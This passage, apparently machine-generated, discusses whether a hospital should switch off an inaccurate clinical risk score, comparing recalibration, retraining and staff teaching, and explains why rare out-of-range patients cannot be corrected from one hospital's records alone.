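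Whether switching off the score helps depends on how many wrong decisions it still prevents. If it prevented three a day instead of one, switching it off would cause 364 extra wrong decisions in the first year. In that case, the hospital should keep the score on and warn staff about the error while it prepares the correction.

Both kinds of update take longer at a small hospital or when a score's outcomes take years to appear, which makes teaching relatively more attractive. Teaching is relatively less attractive when the staff is large and turnover is high, because the cost of lessons, unlike that of recalibration, grows with the number of clinicians.

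The remedies rank differently when out-of-range patients are rare. If one patient in 500 is out of range, this hospital sees about 37 of them a year. Even if 10% of them died, the hospital would need 27 years to record 100 deaths, so neither recalibration nor retraining on its own records could correct their scores. It would have to pool its records with those of many other hospitals, or rely on a flag and the clinician's judgment.
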